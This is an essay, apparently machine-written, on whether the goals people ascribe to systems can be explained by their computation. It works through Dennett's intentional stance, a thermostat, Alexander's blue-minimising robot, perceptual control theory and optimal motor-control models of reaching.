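# Whether the Goals We Ascribe to Agents Can Be Explained by Their Computation

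## What it means to explain a goal by a computation

People explain behaviour by goals. They say that a hand moves because it is reaching for a cup, that a student scribbles because she is trying to solve a puzzle, or that a chess program retreats because it wants to win. These statements are goal ascriptions, which explain or predict a system's behaviour by describing it as directed at an outcome. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes them true. Cognitive science and computer science have sharpened the disagreement by offering another kind of explanation, which traces the behaviour to the computation that produces it.

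Suppose a player leaves a knight where a chess program could take it, and the program doesn't take it. Someone with the code could have predicted this by working through the instructions, which are to list the legal moves, look some way ahead, score the positions reached and play the move with the best score. The player has never seen the code, but he could have made the same prediction by assuming that the program wants to win and noticing that taking the knight would lose it a rook. Both predictions are correct, yet the code seems to explain the move without any desire to win. The desire may be somewhere in the code, or it may be a short way of describing what the code does. It may also be a mistake to ascribe the desire to the program, even if doing so gives correct predictions.

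### Three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. For a chess computer, this would mean following the input energy through the whole machine until it prints a reply, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, we predict from what the thing is designed to do, assuming that every part works. This is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is a good one. Someone playing against a strong chess program works out the program's best move, given the rules and the aim of checkmate, and expects the program to make it.

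*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the intentional stance as a procedure for predicting what a system will do. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. He then predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Rules of thumb fill in the details. The predictor ascribes belief in every truth that bears on the system's interests and that its experience has put within reach. He ascribes desires for survival, food, comfort and the like, and for whatever the system takes to be the best means to them. He assumes perfect rationality at first and revises downward. For example, someone who has never watched mice in mazes can still predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go for the cheese.

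The procedure fits almost anything if we can choose the beliefs and desires freely. A lectern behaves like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We chose that desire to fit what we already knew, which is that the lectern would do nothing. Dennett rules the lectern out because the ascription yields no new predictions.

Ascribing a goal to a system can successfully predict its behaviour without showing how the system works. Dennett accepted this from the start. An intentional prediction does not assume any particular design, so its success cannot confirm one. Stephen Stich (2011) retells an example of Dennett's in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critical essay reprinted in his collected papers. The robot Ruth has internal processes that model those of a woman called Mary as closely as you like. The robot Sally gives the same outputs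 for the same inputs but uses a quite different computational strategy, so her delays and mistakes may not match Mary's. Ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to the robots predicts the actions of both equally well.

According to Dennett, a theorist who calls an event in a brain a message or a command takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a message needs a reader. The theorist repays the loan by finding mechanisms that do the reader's work without an intelligent reader inside them. Ascribing a goal to an agent likewise assumes intelligence, which the agent's computation must then explain.

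### What it takes to know the computation

Eric Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, sets out exactly what it takes to explain a system's behaviour as the computation of a function F. One breaks F into a sequence of simpler functions g₁, …, gₙ, each applied to the result of the one before, so that F = gₙ ∘ … ∘ g₁. One then shows that the system's physical states, under some interpretation, step through the inputs and outputs of that sequence. We must already understand the simpler functions, and the procedure must be what Dietrich calls productive. He explains this term with two devices that output products. Given 4 × 7, one device adds up four sevens, while the other looks up the product in a stored table. They give the same answers for every product in the table, but Dietrich counts only the adding device as a multiplier, because someone had to work out the products before building the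 table. He concedes that if the devices also matched in speed and heat, and nobody could open them, it would be reasonable to credit both with multiplication. The same difficulty arises with goals, because two systems may reach the same outcome in every case anyone has tried even though only one has a mechanism that would produce it in a new case.

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, gave the most familiar scheme for sorting facts of this kind in his book *Vision* (1982). His top level, the computational one, covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the system represents its information and the steps it follows. The hardware level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's labels can mislead, since most people would call the algorithm the computation. In the chess program,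 finding a move that leads towards checkmate is the top-level task, the search and the scoring are the algorithm, and the chips are the hardware.

A goal might appear at the top level, as a description of the problem the system solves, or at the level of the algorithm, as something the system stores and works with. A voltage in the hardware could count as a goal only because of its role in an algorithm. A goal is explicit if the system has a distinct internal state that stands for the outcome and its processes read and use that state. The destination in a route planner is explicit, because changing the entry changes where the planner sends the car. A goal is tacit if it correctly describes the system's behaviour but no internal state stands for it. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares tacit rules to the principles of aerodynamics, which the design of a bird's wing follows without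 representing them. Similarly, a chess program can bring its queen out early though none of its code mentions doing so.

A representation of an outcome is an explicit goal only if the agent's computation uses it. For example, a programmer may describe a program's purpose in a comment at the top of the file, but the computer ignores comments, so the comment is not a goal of the program.

### Found, summarised or explained away

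Learning an agent's computation can explain its goal in two ways. The goal may turn out to be an explicit state in the computation that helps cause the behaviour. Or there may be no such state, but the ascription may still be a true summary of what the computation does. Either way, we can say what the goal consists in. We explain the goal away if we show that there was no goal and why there seemed to be one. For example, an electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a second-best path. The advice was useful for protecting a water pump, but few people who know the physics would say that lightning wants anything. One theory can also explain some mental notions and explain away others. Dietrich argues that if thinking is computation, then both people and computers have states that are about things, but neither makes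 decisions in the ordinary sense of wilfully choosing among alternatives.

Three positions in the philosophy of mind, developed mainly for beliefs and desires, correspond to these outcomes. Realists hold that goals are internal states that cause behaviour. Their leading defender was Jerry Fodor. As Dennett reports Fodor's argument, ascribing beliefs and desires to people predicts their behaviour well, and the best explanation is that the brain contains a cleaner version of the same pattern, written in an inner code or "language of thought" and partly hidden by slips and distractions. Dennett adds in its favour that a finite brain can cope with an almost unlimited range of new sentences and situations, and the only system of representation we know of that can do this is a language, with parts that recombine. He expected some loose version of the language-of-thought hypothesis to prove correct,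 but denied that it had to be.

Interpretivists such as Dennett hold that having a goal is just behaving in ways that ascribing the goal predicts well. Their best argument began as an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Imagine Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and so have no need to ascribe beliefs and desires. The objection is that we might then be believers only in the eyes of less capable observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not understand what happened unless they also saw that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

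Eliminativists hold that there are no goals. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that everyday psychology is an empirical theory that has barely advanced since the ancient Greeks and explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness. Science has discarded other theories with records this poor. Churchland grants that everyday psychology predicts behaviour well, but he expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will drop everyday psychology.

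Realism and eliminativism both treat a goal ascription as a claim about what is inside the system, but they disagree about whether such claims are true. Stich, who takes beliefs to be functional states that cause behaviour, describes the risk in treating them this way: if the brain lacks the organisation that everyday psychology assumes, there are no beliefs or desires. Interpretivism avoids this risk because it claims almost nothing about the inside, but it has trouble with a case that Dennett himself raised. Suppose that some "people" turned out to be organic puppets controlled remotely from Mars. Dennett agrees that this would upset our view of them as believers. Yet, as Stich points out, they would be exactly as predictable as before, so prediction does not seem to be all we care about.

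None of these positions has to hold for every system. A route planner stores its goal, but we can't infer from this that animals or people store theirs.

### When a pattern is real

Critics of interpretivism suspect that it turns goals into a convenient fiction, and Dennett gave them reason to. Stich quotes him describing beliefs and desires as "idealized fictions". Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of the interpretivist consensus, on which there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, only indispensable ways of talking. Dennett replied most fully in 1991, when he asked what makes any pattern real.

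Dennett's test case is a small picture of ten rows of ninety dots, printed as alternating black and white bars ten dots wide, with some random noise. The simplest way to transmit the picture is to list all 900 dots, at one bit each. A shorter way is to state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds it.

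By standard information theory, if each dot has a chance p of being the wrong colour, describing the exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits on average, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). With 1 per cent of the dots wrong, that is about 73 bits, plus a few for the rule. With 25 per cent wrong, it is about 730, still fewer than the 900 needed to list every dot. At 50 per cent, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so the rule no longer shortens the description, and the dots no longer form bars.

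Dennett applies the idea to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At the next tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. These rules determine everything that happens in the grid, and nothing is hidden. A configuration of perhaps ten trillion cells can form a universal computer, and so run a chess program. An observer could calculate the future cell by cell, but one who recognised the chess player could instead work out White's best move and predict the next configuration from that. This would take a tiny fraction of the computation, at some risk of error. Knowing the physics completely does not make the chess player unreal.

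Dennett shows, against Fodor, that a sharp pattern need not come from a sharp original. He scattered black dots around five centres, so that they thinned out gradually on either side. He then repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at random on the picture, each time turning all the dots in the slit to the majority colour. Sharp-edged bars emerged, although there were none at the start. This doesn't establish whether brains work this way, but it does mean that we can't infer from an orderly pattern of behaviour that there is an orderly copy of it in the head.

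Dennett accepts that, under this definition, two interpreters may each predict a woman called Ella well over the years and still disagree about whether she will kill herself, each dismissing the other's successes as noise. Both patterns can be real, and then no deeper fact settles which desires are hers. So the reply shows that goals need not be fictions, but not that a system has only one set of them. Later writers have tried to tighten the test. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds the extent of Dennett's realism unclear, and counts a pattern as well instantiated only if a short program can compute the interpretation by which we find it in the physical system. Martínez and a co-author derive a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data when given certain other information.

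### Too much rationality

Stich's main complaint is that the intentional stance expects more rationality than people have. Suppose a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change. Anyone would suppose that the boy is bad at sums, but someone who insists that he is rational must suppose instead that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat. The same problem arises with desires. Brown dislikes heat, yet he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. It is hard to argue that he ought to want that spider, so a rule that ascribes the desires a system ought to have will miss the goal that explains his whole trip.

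Evolution does not guarantee the missing rationality either. Selection favours useful beliefs, even false ones, and an animal that wrongly avoids every food resembling one that made it ill may do very well. *The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) distinguishes between false beliefs that come from a breakdown in the system and those that arise when it is running normally.

Dennett answers, in passages that Stich quotes, that we learn from experience where people go wrong and correct our predictions, but that we add these corrections to a framework that remains normative. He resisted writing a fixed allowance for error into the concept of belief, comparing this to a rule of chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves. Stich would drop the normative ideal altogether. On his account, we measure other people against ourselves, so we can say what someone believes when their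 mistakes are familiar but not when they are bizarre.

Dennett's answer seems adequate as a description of what predictors do, but it weakens the evidence for any particular goal. When a system misses an outcome, one can conclude that it was aiming at something else or that it was aiming at this and is not very good at it, and a predictor who may adjust the goal and the competence together can fit nearly any behaviour. Some formal versions of the stance therefore give competence a number of its own. Another remedy is to look inside. For a thermostat, a person or a language model, that means asking:

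1. What does the goal ascription predict, and could we have predicted it as easily without the goal?
2. What does the system compute, and by what steps?
3. Does anything in that computation answer to the goal, either as a state that the system reads and uses or as a regularity that the ascription truly sums up?

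## A thermostat and a robot that shoots at blue things

A thermostat is about the simplest device that people describe as having a goal. They say it is trying to keep the room at 20 °C, and anyone who opens the case can see everything it does to achieve this. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2011) imagined a robot whose program takes only a few lines to describe, and he concluded that it has no goal. The robot is similar enough to the thermostat that it is hard to see how only one of them could have a goal.

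### A heated room on a cold night

A thermostat works by negative feedback, which means it measures how far a quantity is from a set value and acts to reduce the difference. The householder chooses the set value by turning a dial, say to 20 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, called the sensed value, and the error is the set value minus the sensed value. The thermostat switches the heater on if the error is above zero and off otherwise. The heater warms the room, which changes the sensed value, and the cycle repeats.

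Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the thermostat takes a reading every ten minutes. In that time the room loses 2 per cent of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the heater adds 1 °C if it is on. A room at temperature T therefore moves to T − 0.02(T − T_out) + h, where T_out is the outdoor temperature and h is 1 with the heater on and 0 with it off. If the room starts at 19 °C, this is what happens:

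| Minutes | Sensed value (°C) | Error (°C) | Heater | Ten minutes later (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.00 | 1.00 | on | 19.62 |
| 10 | 19.62 | 0.38 | on | 20.23 |
| 20 | 20.23 | −0.23 | off | 19.82 |
| 30 | 19.82 | 0.18 | on | 20.43 |
| 40 | 20.43 | −0.43 | off | 20.02 |

From then on the room stays between about 19.6 and 20.6 °C, with the heater on about 40 per cent of the time. If we say that the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C, we can predict that the heater will run longer when someone opens a window. But predicting this from the rule for the switch takes hardly any more effort, so the intentional stance has almost no advantage here.

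The thermostat does seem to have an explicit goal. The dial setting is a distinct state that the mechanism uses, and turning it to 22 °C brings the room to about 22 °C. *The Things We Do* similarly treats the speed a driver sets on a car's cruise control as the system's goal.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Scientists used to distrust talk of purpose because a goal lies in the future. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes their worry that a state can hardly influence the present if it does not exist yet. Feedback avoids this problem because the thermostat responds to the current difference between the room's temperature and the target.

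In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow built a general account of purpose on this idea. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap between the current state of affairs and a goal.

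The essay classifies behaviour from the outside, by what goes into an object and what comes out. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target therefore behaves purposefully. A clock does not, because it moves towards no final condition, even though someone designed it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way.

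The essay reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that the error controls while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog may be too fast to correct, which would make it purposeful but not teleological. So only teleology is strictly the same thing as negative feedback, although Rosenblueth and colleagues complicate the distinction by adding that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. They are also inconsistent about whether purposes are real. Their definition makes purpose depend on how we may interpret behaviour, but a few lines later they call the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact.

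Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that these definitions are too broad. He noted that a motionless object would exhibit "behaviour" as long as other things moved around it. The definition of a goal is also too broad. A clock that runs down stops with its hands at a particular hour, so it reaches a final condition with a definite relation to something else. We don't call that its goal, because we know what clocks are for. Taylor suspected that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes.

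Requiring feedback rules out the clock but not a lake with an outlet, though few people would say the lake aims at its usual level. Taylor takes negative feedback to mean that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. When heavy rain raises the lake, the higher level pushes more water through the outlet, and the level falls again.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor by asking readers to imagine a car following a man down a road in order to run him over. They asked whether the analysis would change in any important way if sensors and mechanical controls steered the car instead of a driver. It would make very little difference to predicting the car's path. But Taylor thought that purpose requires a belief and a desire, even if only tacit ones, and the path alone does not show whether the car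 has either. Nahas (2025) defends a related view in *Organisms as Agents*, that a goal must belong to an agent and that an artefact gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it. On this view, 20 °C is the householder's goal, and the thermostat is a means to it.

I think the lake shows that negative feedback, in this broad sense, isn't enough for a goal. It doesn't show that the thermostat lacks one, because the thermostat responds to a measurement of the temperature, which can be wrong, while the lake responds directly to its own level.

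### Why anyone would ascribe beliefs to a thermostat

In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He ascribed three to it: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. In his view, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us predict, repair or improve the machine. It is easiest to justify for machines whose workings we know, such as thermostats, but most useful for machines whose workings we don't. McCarthy compared including thermostats in a theory of belief to including zero and one in a theory of numbers. The theory would be worse without them, even though nobody needs arithmetic to deal with collections that small.

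The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats has failed. His reply assumes what is in dispute, but it does show a drawback of McCarthy's approach. If a belief is only a state that helps us predict what the switch will do, we learn little about what people have by saying that a thermostat has one.

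Dennett also ascribed a few beliefs and desires to the thermostat, but he noticed that they are only loosely connected to the room. The same device could regulate the water in a tank without any internal change, so its "too cold" state is about a room only because someone has put it in one. If engineers added sensors for sunlight and open windows, a record of when people are at home, and a way to order fuel, the device would suit fewer and fewer surroundings. Eventually, the only sensible interpretation of its states would be that they are about a heated house. Dennett denied that real representation suddenly appears at any point in this series of additions. So the dial setting is clearly a state that the thermostat uses, but it represents a warm room only to a small degree.

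### The blue-minimising robot

Alexander's robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. Its whole program is to move forward a certain distance, sweep the camera around, analyse the average colour of the image and, if the blue component passes a threshold, stop and fire at the part of the world that looks blue before continuing.

People watching the robot would say that it destroys blue objects. They might guess that surgeons use it on cancer cells marked with blue dye, or that a government built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Their guess about its goal predicts its behavior well until someone projects a blue hologram from a grey projector. A robot that wanted less blue would destroy the projector, but this one ignores it and fires through the hologram, and does the same on every later visit.

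It does no better when someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't stop anyone from fitting the lens. Once the lens is on, the robot shoots at yellow things and leaves blue ones alone. Giving it human-level intelligence in a side module would not help, since the module has no control over the laser. (Alexander meant to extend the argument to people.)

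We could keep ascribing a goal to the robot by making the goal more complicated, for example by saying that the robot minimises whatever its present visual system represents as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, adding terms to a formula until it fits every data point, whether or not it captures anything real. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor". It carries out its instructions and has no utility function, meaning it does not score outcomes and try to get the highest score. The government may have wanted to get rid of terrorists, but the code does not contain that goal.

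### Rainbows and kobolds

Richard Kennaway, who works on control systems, objected in the comments. He wrote that arguing the robot has no goal because it just runs a program is like arguing that it has no goal because it consists of atoms. He thinks goals are like rainbows, which still exist after science explained them, and not like kobolds, the goblins that miners blamed for their troubles until science explained them away. He defines a goal as the controlled variable of a control system, which is a quantity that the system keeps near a set value despite disturbances. The robot's controlled variable is the number of blue objects, its set value is zero, and firing the laser brings that number closer to zero. If some blue objects are immune to lasers, the robot is still a control system, but it faces a disturbance it can't overcome.

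Alexander replied that the goal cannot be just another name for the program, because the two lead us to predict different behaviour. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because then more terrorists would survive. The blue-minimising robot would let the hacker go ahead. Alexander conceded that this robot has goals in Kennaway's sense, and restated his thesis as the claim that these goals are neither reflective nor independent of context.

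Kennaway compared the robot to a thermostat. A thermostat taken off the wall is a plain stimulus-response device, in which a cold sensor closes a switch and a warm one opens it. When it is put back, it controls a temperature, although its mechanism hasn't changed. A control system in this sense includes the surroundings through which its actions affect what it senses. The robot likewise controls something only where lasers destroy what they hit, and nobody could discover that from its code alone.

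A thermostat does no better than the robot by Alexander's standard. It doesn't resist when someone turns the dial, and it won't find another way to heat the room if the heater breaks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to expect of a system when we say it has a goal. Alexander expects it to use whatever means it has, as someone taking the intentional stance would by assuming it is rational. Kennaway expects only that its usual action will oppose disturbances. The thermostat and the robot can meet Kennaway's expectation while falling far short of Alexander's.

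Another commenter suggested a criterion between these two, that a system with a goal brings about the same outcome when the context changes. A further comment added that the means should vary with circumstances while the end stays fairly constant. This seems better than requiring a system to defend its goal. A route planner meets the criterion because it finds another way when a road is closed, even though it lets anyone change the destination. The robot fails because it has only one means and uses it whether or not it works. But every system, including a person, fails in some contexts, so the criterion measures how robust a goal is, and someone still has to decide which changes of context are fair.

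We also learn little from the criterion about how an agent works internally. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, proposed a robot that behaves like Alexander's but works differently. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and gives a negative score to every blue cell that remains. This robot has an explicit goal and computes the consequences of its actions, but it would be as helpless against the hologram as the original, because nothing in its model distinguishes a hologram from a blue object.

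### Disturbing the candidate

Kennaway took his definition of a goal from perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to control what they perceive. William Powers, who developed the theory, presented it in 1978 as part of a middle ground between B. F. Skinner, who thought that outside forces produce behaviour that only looks spontaneous, and psychologists such as Abraham Maslow, who wrote of higher motives. In the full theory, an organism has a hierarchy of control systems, and the higher systems adjust the set values of the lower ones.

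Powers also devised a test to find out what a system controls. The experimenter picks a quantity, works out how far a disturbance would move it if the system did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the quantity moves much less than expected, she looks for the action that cancels the disturbance and checks that the system senses the quantity, for instance by blocking the sensor to see whether control fails.

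Suppose that the temperature outside our heated room falls from 0 to −10 °C. If the heater kept running 40 per cent of the time, the room would eventually cool to about 10 °C. With the thermostat working, the heater runs about 60 per cent of the time, and the room stays between about 19.4 and 20.4 °C. The thermostat has reduced a 10 °C drop in the room's temperature to about 0.2 °C, so the room's temperature appears to be the controlled variable. If the outside temperature fell below −30 °C, even a heater that never switched off could not keep the room at 20 °C.

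If a candle near the sensor keeps it 3 °C warmer than the rest of the room, the sensor stays at about 20 °C and the room cools to about 17 °C. The thermostat controls the temperature of its sensor, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the two match. Kennaway used the candle to show that it is misleading to treat a disturbance as a stimulus that produces a response. Someone who didn't know about the thermostat would conclude that candles cool rooms. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin similarly argues that the study of behaviour in general assumes a one-way path from cause to effect, which does not fit any system with negative feedback.

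The test gives a similar result for the robot. The amount of blue in the camera's signal is a better candidate for the controlled variable than the number of blue objects. The robot destroys a blue cup put in its path, but with the inverting lens on, blue cups can pile up while yellow ones disappear. Even the amount of blue in the signal is under weaker control than the thermostat's temperature. The thermostat keeps the heater on until the error is gone, whereas the robot fires and moves on, and its program never checks whether the blue has gone.

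Alexander objected that a robot with the goal of seeing less blue would shoot its own camera once and then stay still. A commenter answered that systems need not pursue their goals efficiently. That is fair if a goal is only a variable that the system controls, since a control system need not search for better ways to control it. But then ascribing the goal lets us predict much less than the word "goal" usually suggests.

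The test narrows down which parts of each device could correspond to a goal. The thermostat has a set value for its sensor reading, and the robot has a threshold for the blue in its camera image. If the set value counts as an explicit goal, it is hard to deny that the threshold does too, though both are very modest goals. The thermostat has no state that distinguishes a warm room from a warm sensor, and the robot has none that distinguishes a world without blue from an image without blue. The larger goals we ascribe to them are therefore accurate summaries only in surroundings where their sensor readings match the world.

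The test cannot establish whether a controlled variable should be called a goal. Its result also depends on which quantities the experimenter thinks to test, since a robot that shot at every object would look just like a blue-minimiser in a room where everything was blue. Because the test uses only behaviour, it gives the same result for Alexander's robot as for Dai's, although only Dai's robot predicts what its shots will do.

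## A hand reaching for a target

A person reaching for a cup also behaves like a control system. If the cup moves or someone knocks her arm, her hand still ends up at the cup. But she has endless ways to reach it, while a thermostat has only one way to warm a room. She can swing her elbow out or tuck it in, follow a curved or straight path, and speed up early or late. Even with her arm in one position, she can tense opposing muscles a little or a lot and produce the same force. Movement scientists call this surplus of options redundancy.

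People's reaches are nevertheless much alike. A hand moving between two points on a table follows a nearly straight path, and its speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve. If we say that she wants the cup, we can predict where her hand will stop but not how it will get there. To predict how, researchers ascribe a second goal to the arm, which is to minimize a cost function. This function scores every possible movement, and researchers hypothesize that people make the movement with the lowest score. We therefore have two goals to look for in the computation, reaching the cup and minimizing the score.

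### Smooth movements

In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that people minimise jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. A lift that starts with a lurch has high jerk. For a hand that moves a distance D along a line in a time T, the cost is

C = ½ ∫ (d³x/dt³)² dt, taken from t = 0 to t = T.

The calculus of variations, which finds the curve that makes such an integral smallest, requires the sixth derivative of x to be zero. The position must therefore be a polynomial with powers of time no higher than the fifth, and such a polynomial has six coefficients. Six conditions settle them: the hand starts at x₀ and ends at x₀ + D, and its speed and acceleration are zero at both ends. The result is

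x(t) = x₀ + D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵),

where s = t/T is the share of the movement time that has passed. The speed is 30(D/T)s²(1 − s)², which peaks halfway through at 1.875 D/T. For a reach of 30 cm in 0.6 seconds, the average speed is 0.5 m/s and the peak is about 0.94 m/s:

| Time (s) | Distance covered (cm) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 3.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 15.0 | 0.94 |
| 0.45 | 26.9 | 0.53 |
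| 0.60 | 30.0 | 0 |

Once we know the distance and the duration, the formula has nothing left to adjust, so its prediction is bold. It is also fairly accurate. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) reports reaches in which the peak speed was between 1.8 and 2.1 times the average. However, participants spent only about 42 per cent of each movement speeding up, whereas the symmetrical minimum-jerk curve predicts half.

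Chris Harris and Daniel Wolpert arrived at nearly the same curve in 1998 without mentioning smoothness. They started from the fact that commands to muscles are noisy, and larger commands are noisier. Suppose the random error in a push has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the push's size. A single push of two units has an error variance of 0.2² = 0.04. Two separate pushes of one unit have a total variance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so spreading out the effort makes the result more accurate. Harris and Wolpert looked for the sequence of commands that would make the hand's final position vary least from one attempt to the next. Sudden changes of speed need large commands, so the best sequence avoids them, and the hand's speed rises and falls in a smooth bell-shaped curve.

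The minimum-variance account has the advantage of explaining why smoothness would matter and why faster reaches are less accurate. But behaviour hardly distinguishes the two accounts for reaches from one point to another. According to Berret and colleagues, both make acceptable predictions, and so does a third account, in which the movement minimises changes in the turning forces at the joints. We can call behaviour as-if optimisation when it fits the optimum of a cost function that the system may not compute. A person whose hand follows the minimum-jerk curve moves as if she were minimising jerk, but she may have no internal state that represents jerk.

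### Correcting only the errors that matter

In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan rejected the idea that the nervous system uses such a cost to plan the best path in advance and then makes the arm follow it. They pointed out that people reach their goals reliably but rarely repeat a movement in detail. If the nervous system had replaced the goal with one particular path, it would correct every departure from that path, including harmless ones.

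In their theory, the nervous system keeps correcting the movement as it goes along. At each moment it estimates the state of the arm, meaning quantities such as the hand's position, its velocity and the forces on it. Sensory reports are noisy and arrive late, so the estimate also relies on a prediction from the last command:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Ax̂ₜ + Buₜ + Kₜ(yₜ − Hx̂ₜ).

Here x̂ is the estimated state and u is the command. A describes how the arm would move by itself, and B describes what the command adds. The last term compares the sensory report y with the report Hx̂ that the estimate implied, and K determines how far the difference changes the estimate. The next command is then

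uₜ = −Lₜx̂ₜ.

This rule is the policy, or control law, and L is the feedback gain, which turns an estimated state into a command.

The gains come from a quadratic cost function that penalises task errors and effort, so doubling either one quadruples its penalty. In their simulations, Todorov and Jordan calculated the gains before the movement began, working backwards from its end. The loop that steers the simulated hand therefore contains the gains but not the cost function.

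In one simulation, the hand had to pass through one point and stop at another. The state consisted of ten numbers, six for the hand's position, velocity and force in two dimensions, and four for the coordinates of the two points. Changing those four numbers would make the same policy take the hand elsewhere. So if people's nervous systems work like this simulation, the place a person reaches for is an explicit goal, while the trade-off between accuracy and effort is a tacit one.

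The theory's most distinctive prediction is that people leave errors alone when they don't affect the task. Todorov and Jordan illustrate this in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* with two points that start 20 cm apart on a line and have to stop at the same place, wherever that is. If a disturbance shifts both points 2 cm to the right, there is nothing to correct. If it moves only one of them 2 cm away from the other, the correction that takes the least effort is to move each point 1 cm. This takes 1² + 1² = 2 units of effort if effort grows with the square of the distance, while moving one point the whole way takes 4. In the simulations, the points always stopped close together, but where they met varied a good deal.

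More generally, Todorov and Jordan ask how a disturbance changes the cost-to-go, the total cost still expected before the movement ends. If the cost-to-go stays the same, the best controller doesn't correct the disturbance. A correction would take effort and could introduce a new error, because larger commands are noisier. They showed mathematically that this holds for a wide class of systems, at least for small disturbances.

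In one of Todorov and Jordan's experiments, people moved a hand through either five or 21 targets along much the same path. With five targets, the hand's position varied more between the targets than at them, as the theory predicts. To check whether a planned path could explain this, Todorov and Jordan built controllers that followed the average path from each condition. These predicted more variation everywhere in the faster, five-target condition, but no extra rise between the targets. They found a similar effect in older data from eight people who either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. They measured how unevenly the variation was spread by dividing the difference between its largest and smallest values along the path by its average. The result was 2.10 for the targets and 1.43 for the curves.

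These experiments resemble the test for a controlled variable, except that natural noise replaces the experimenter's disturbance. People keep the hand's position at the targets steady, so the targets explain their movements better than a path does. The experiments give much weaker evidence about the cost function, because a controller could correct the right errors without computing which corrections minimize it.

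### A controller with a gain of two

An extremely simple system makes it clear how little a policy reveals about a cost. Let x be the hand's distance from the target, and suppose that the command u sets the hand's velocity directly, so that x′ = u. The cost to minimise is

∫ (qx² + ru²) dt,

where q is the weight on being away from the target and r is the weight on effort. If the policy is u = −kx, the distance shrinks as x₀e⁻ᵏᵗ, and the total cost works out as

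(x₀²/2)(q/k + rk).

A larger gain k reduces the first term because the hand arrives sooner, but increases the second because the hand moves faster. The total is smallest when k = √(q/r), and control theory shows that no other kind of policy does better. With q = 4 and r = 1, the best gain is 2.

Now suppose that an engineer opens a controller and finds only the rule u = −2x. Nothing in the controller stands for q or r. The weights 4 and 1 fit its behaviour, but so do 8 and 2, or any other pair with q/r = 4. This is partly a matter of units, since doubling every cost leaves their order unchanged. But a cost with a completely different meaning fits just as well. Consider

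∫ (u + 2x)² dt,

which penalises nothing except departures from the rule itself. Multiplying out the bracket gives 4x² + u² + 4xu. Because u = x′, the extra term 4xu is the rate of change of 2x², so it adds up to −2x₀² over any path that ends at the target. It therefore makes no difference to which path is best. We could say that the controller aims to reach the target cheaply, or that it aims to do exactly what it does, and its behaviour would never contradict either.

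This is a case of underdetermination, in which the same behaviour fits several goals. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) point out in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* that every behaviour is optimal for at least one cost function, the one that measures deviation from that observed behaviour. Finding that a movement is optimal for some cost function is therefore not a discovery in itself.

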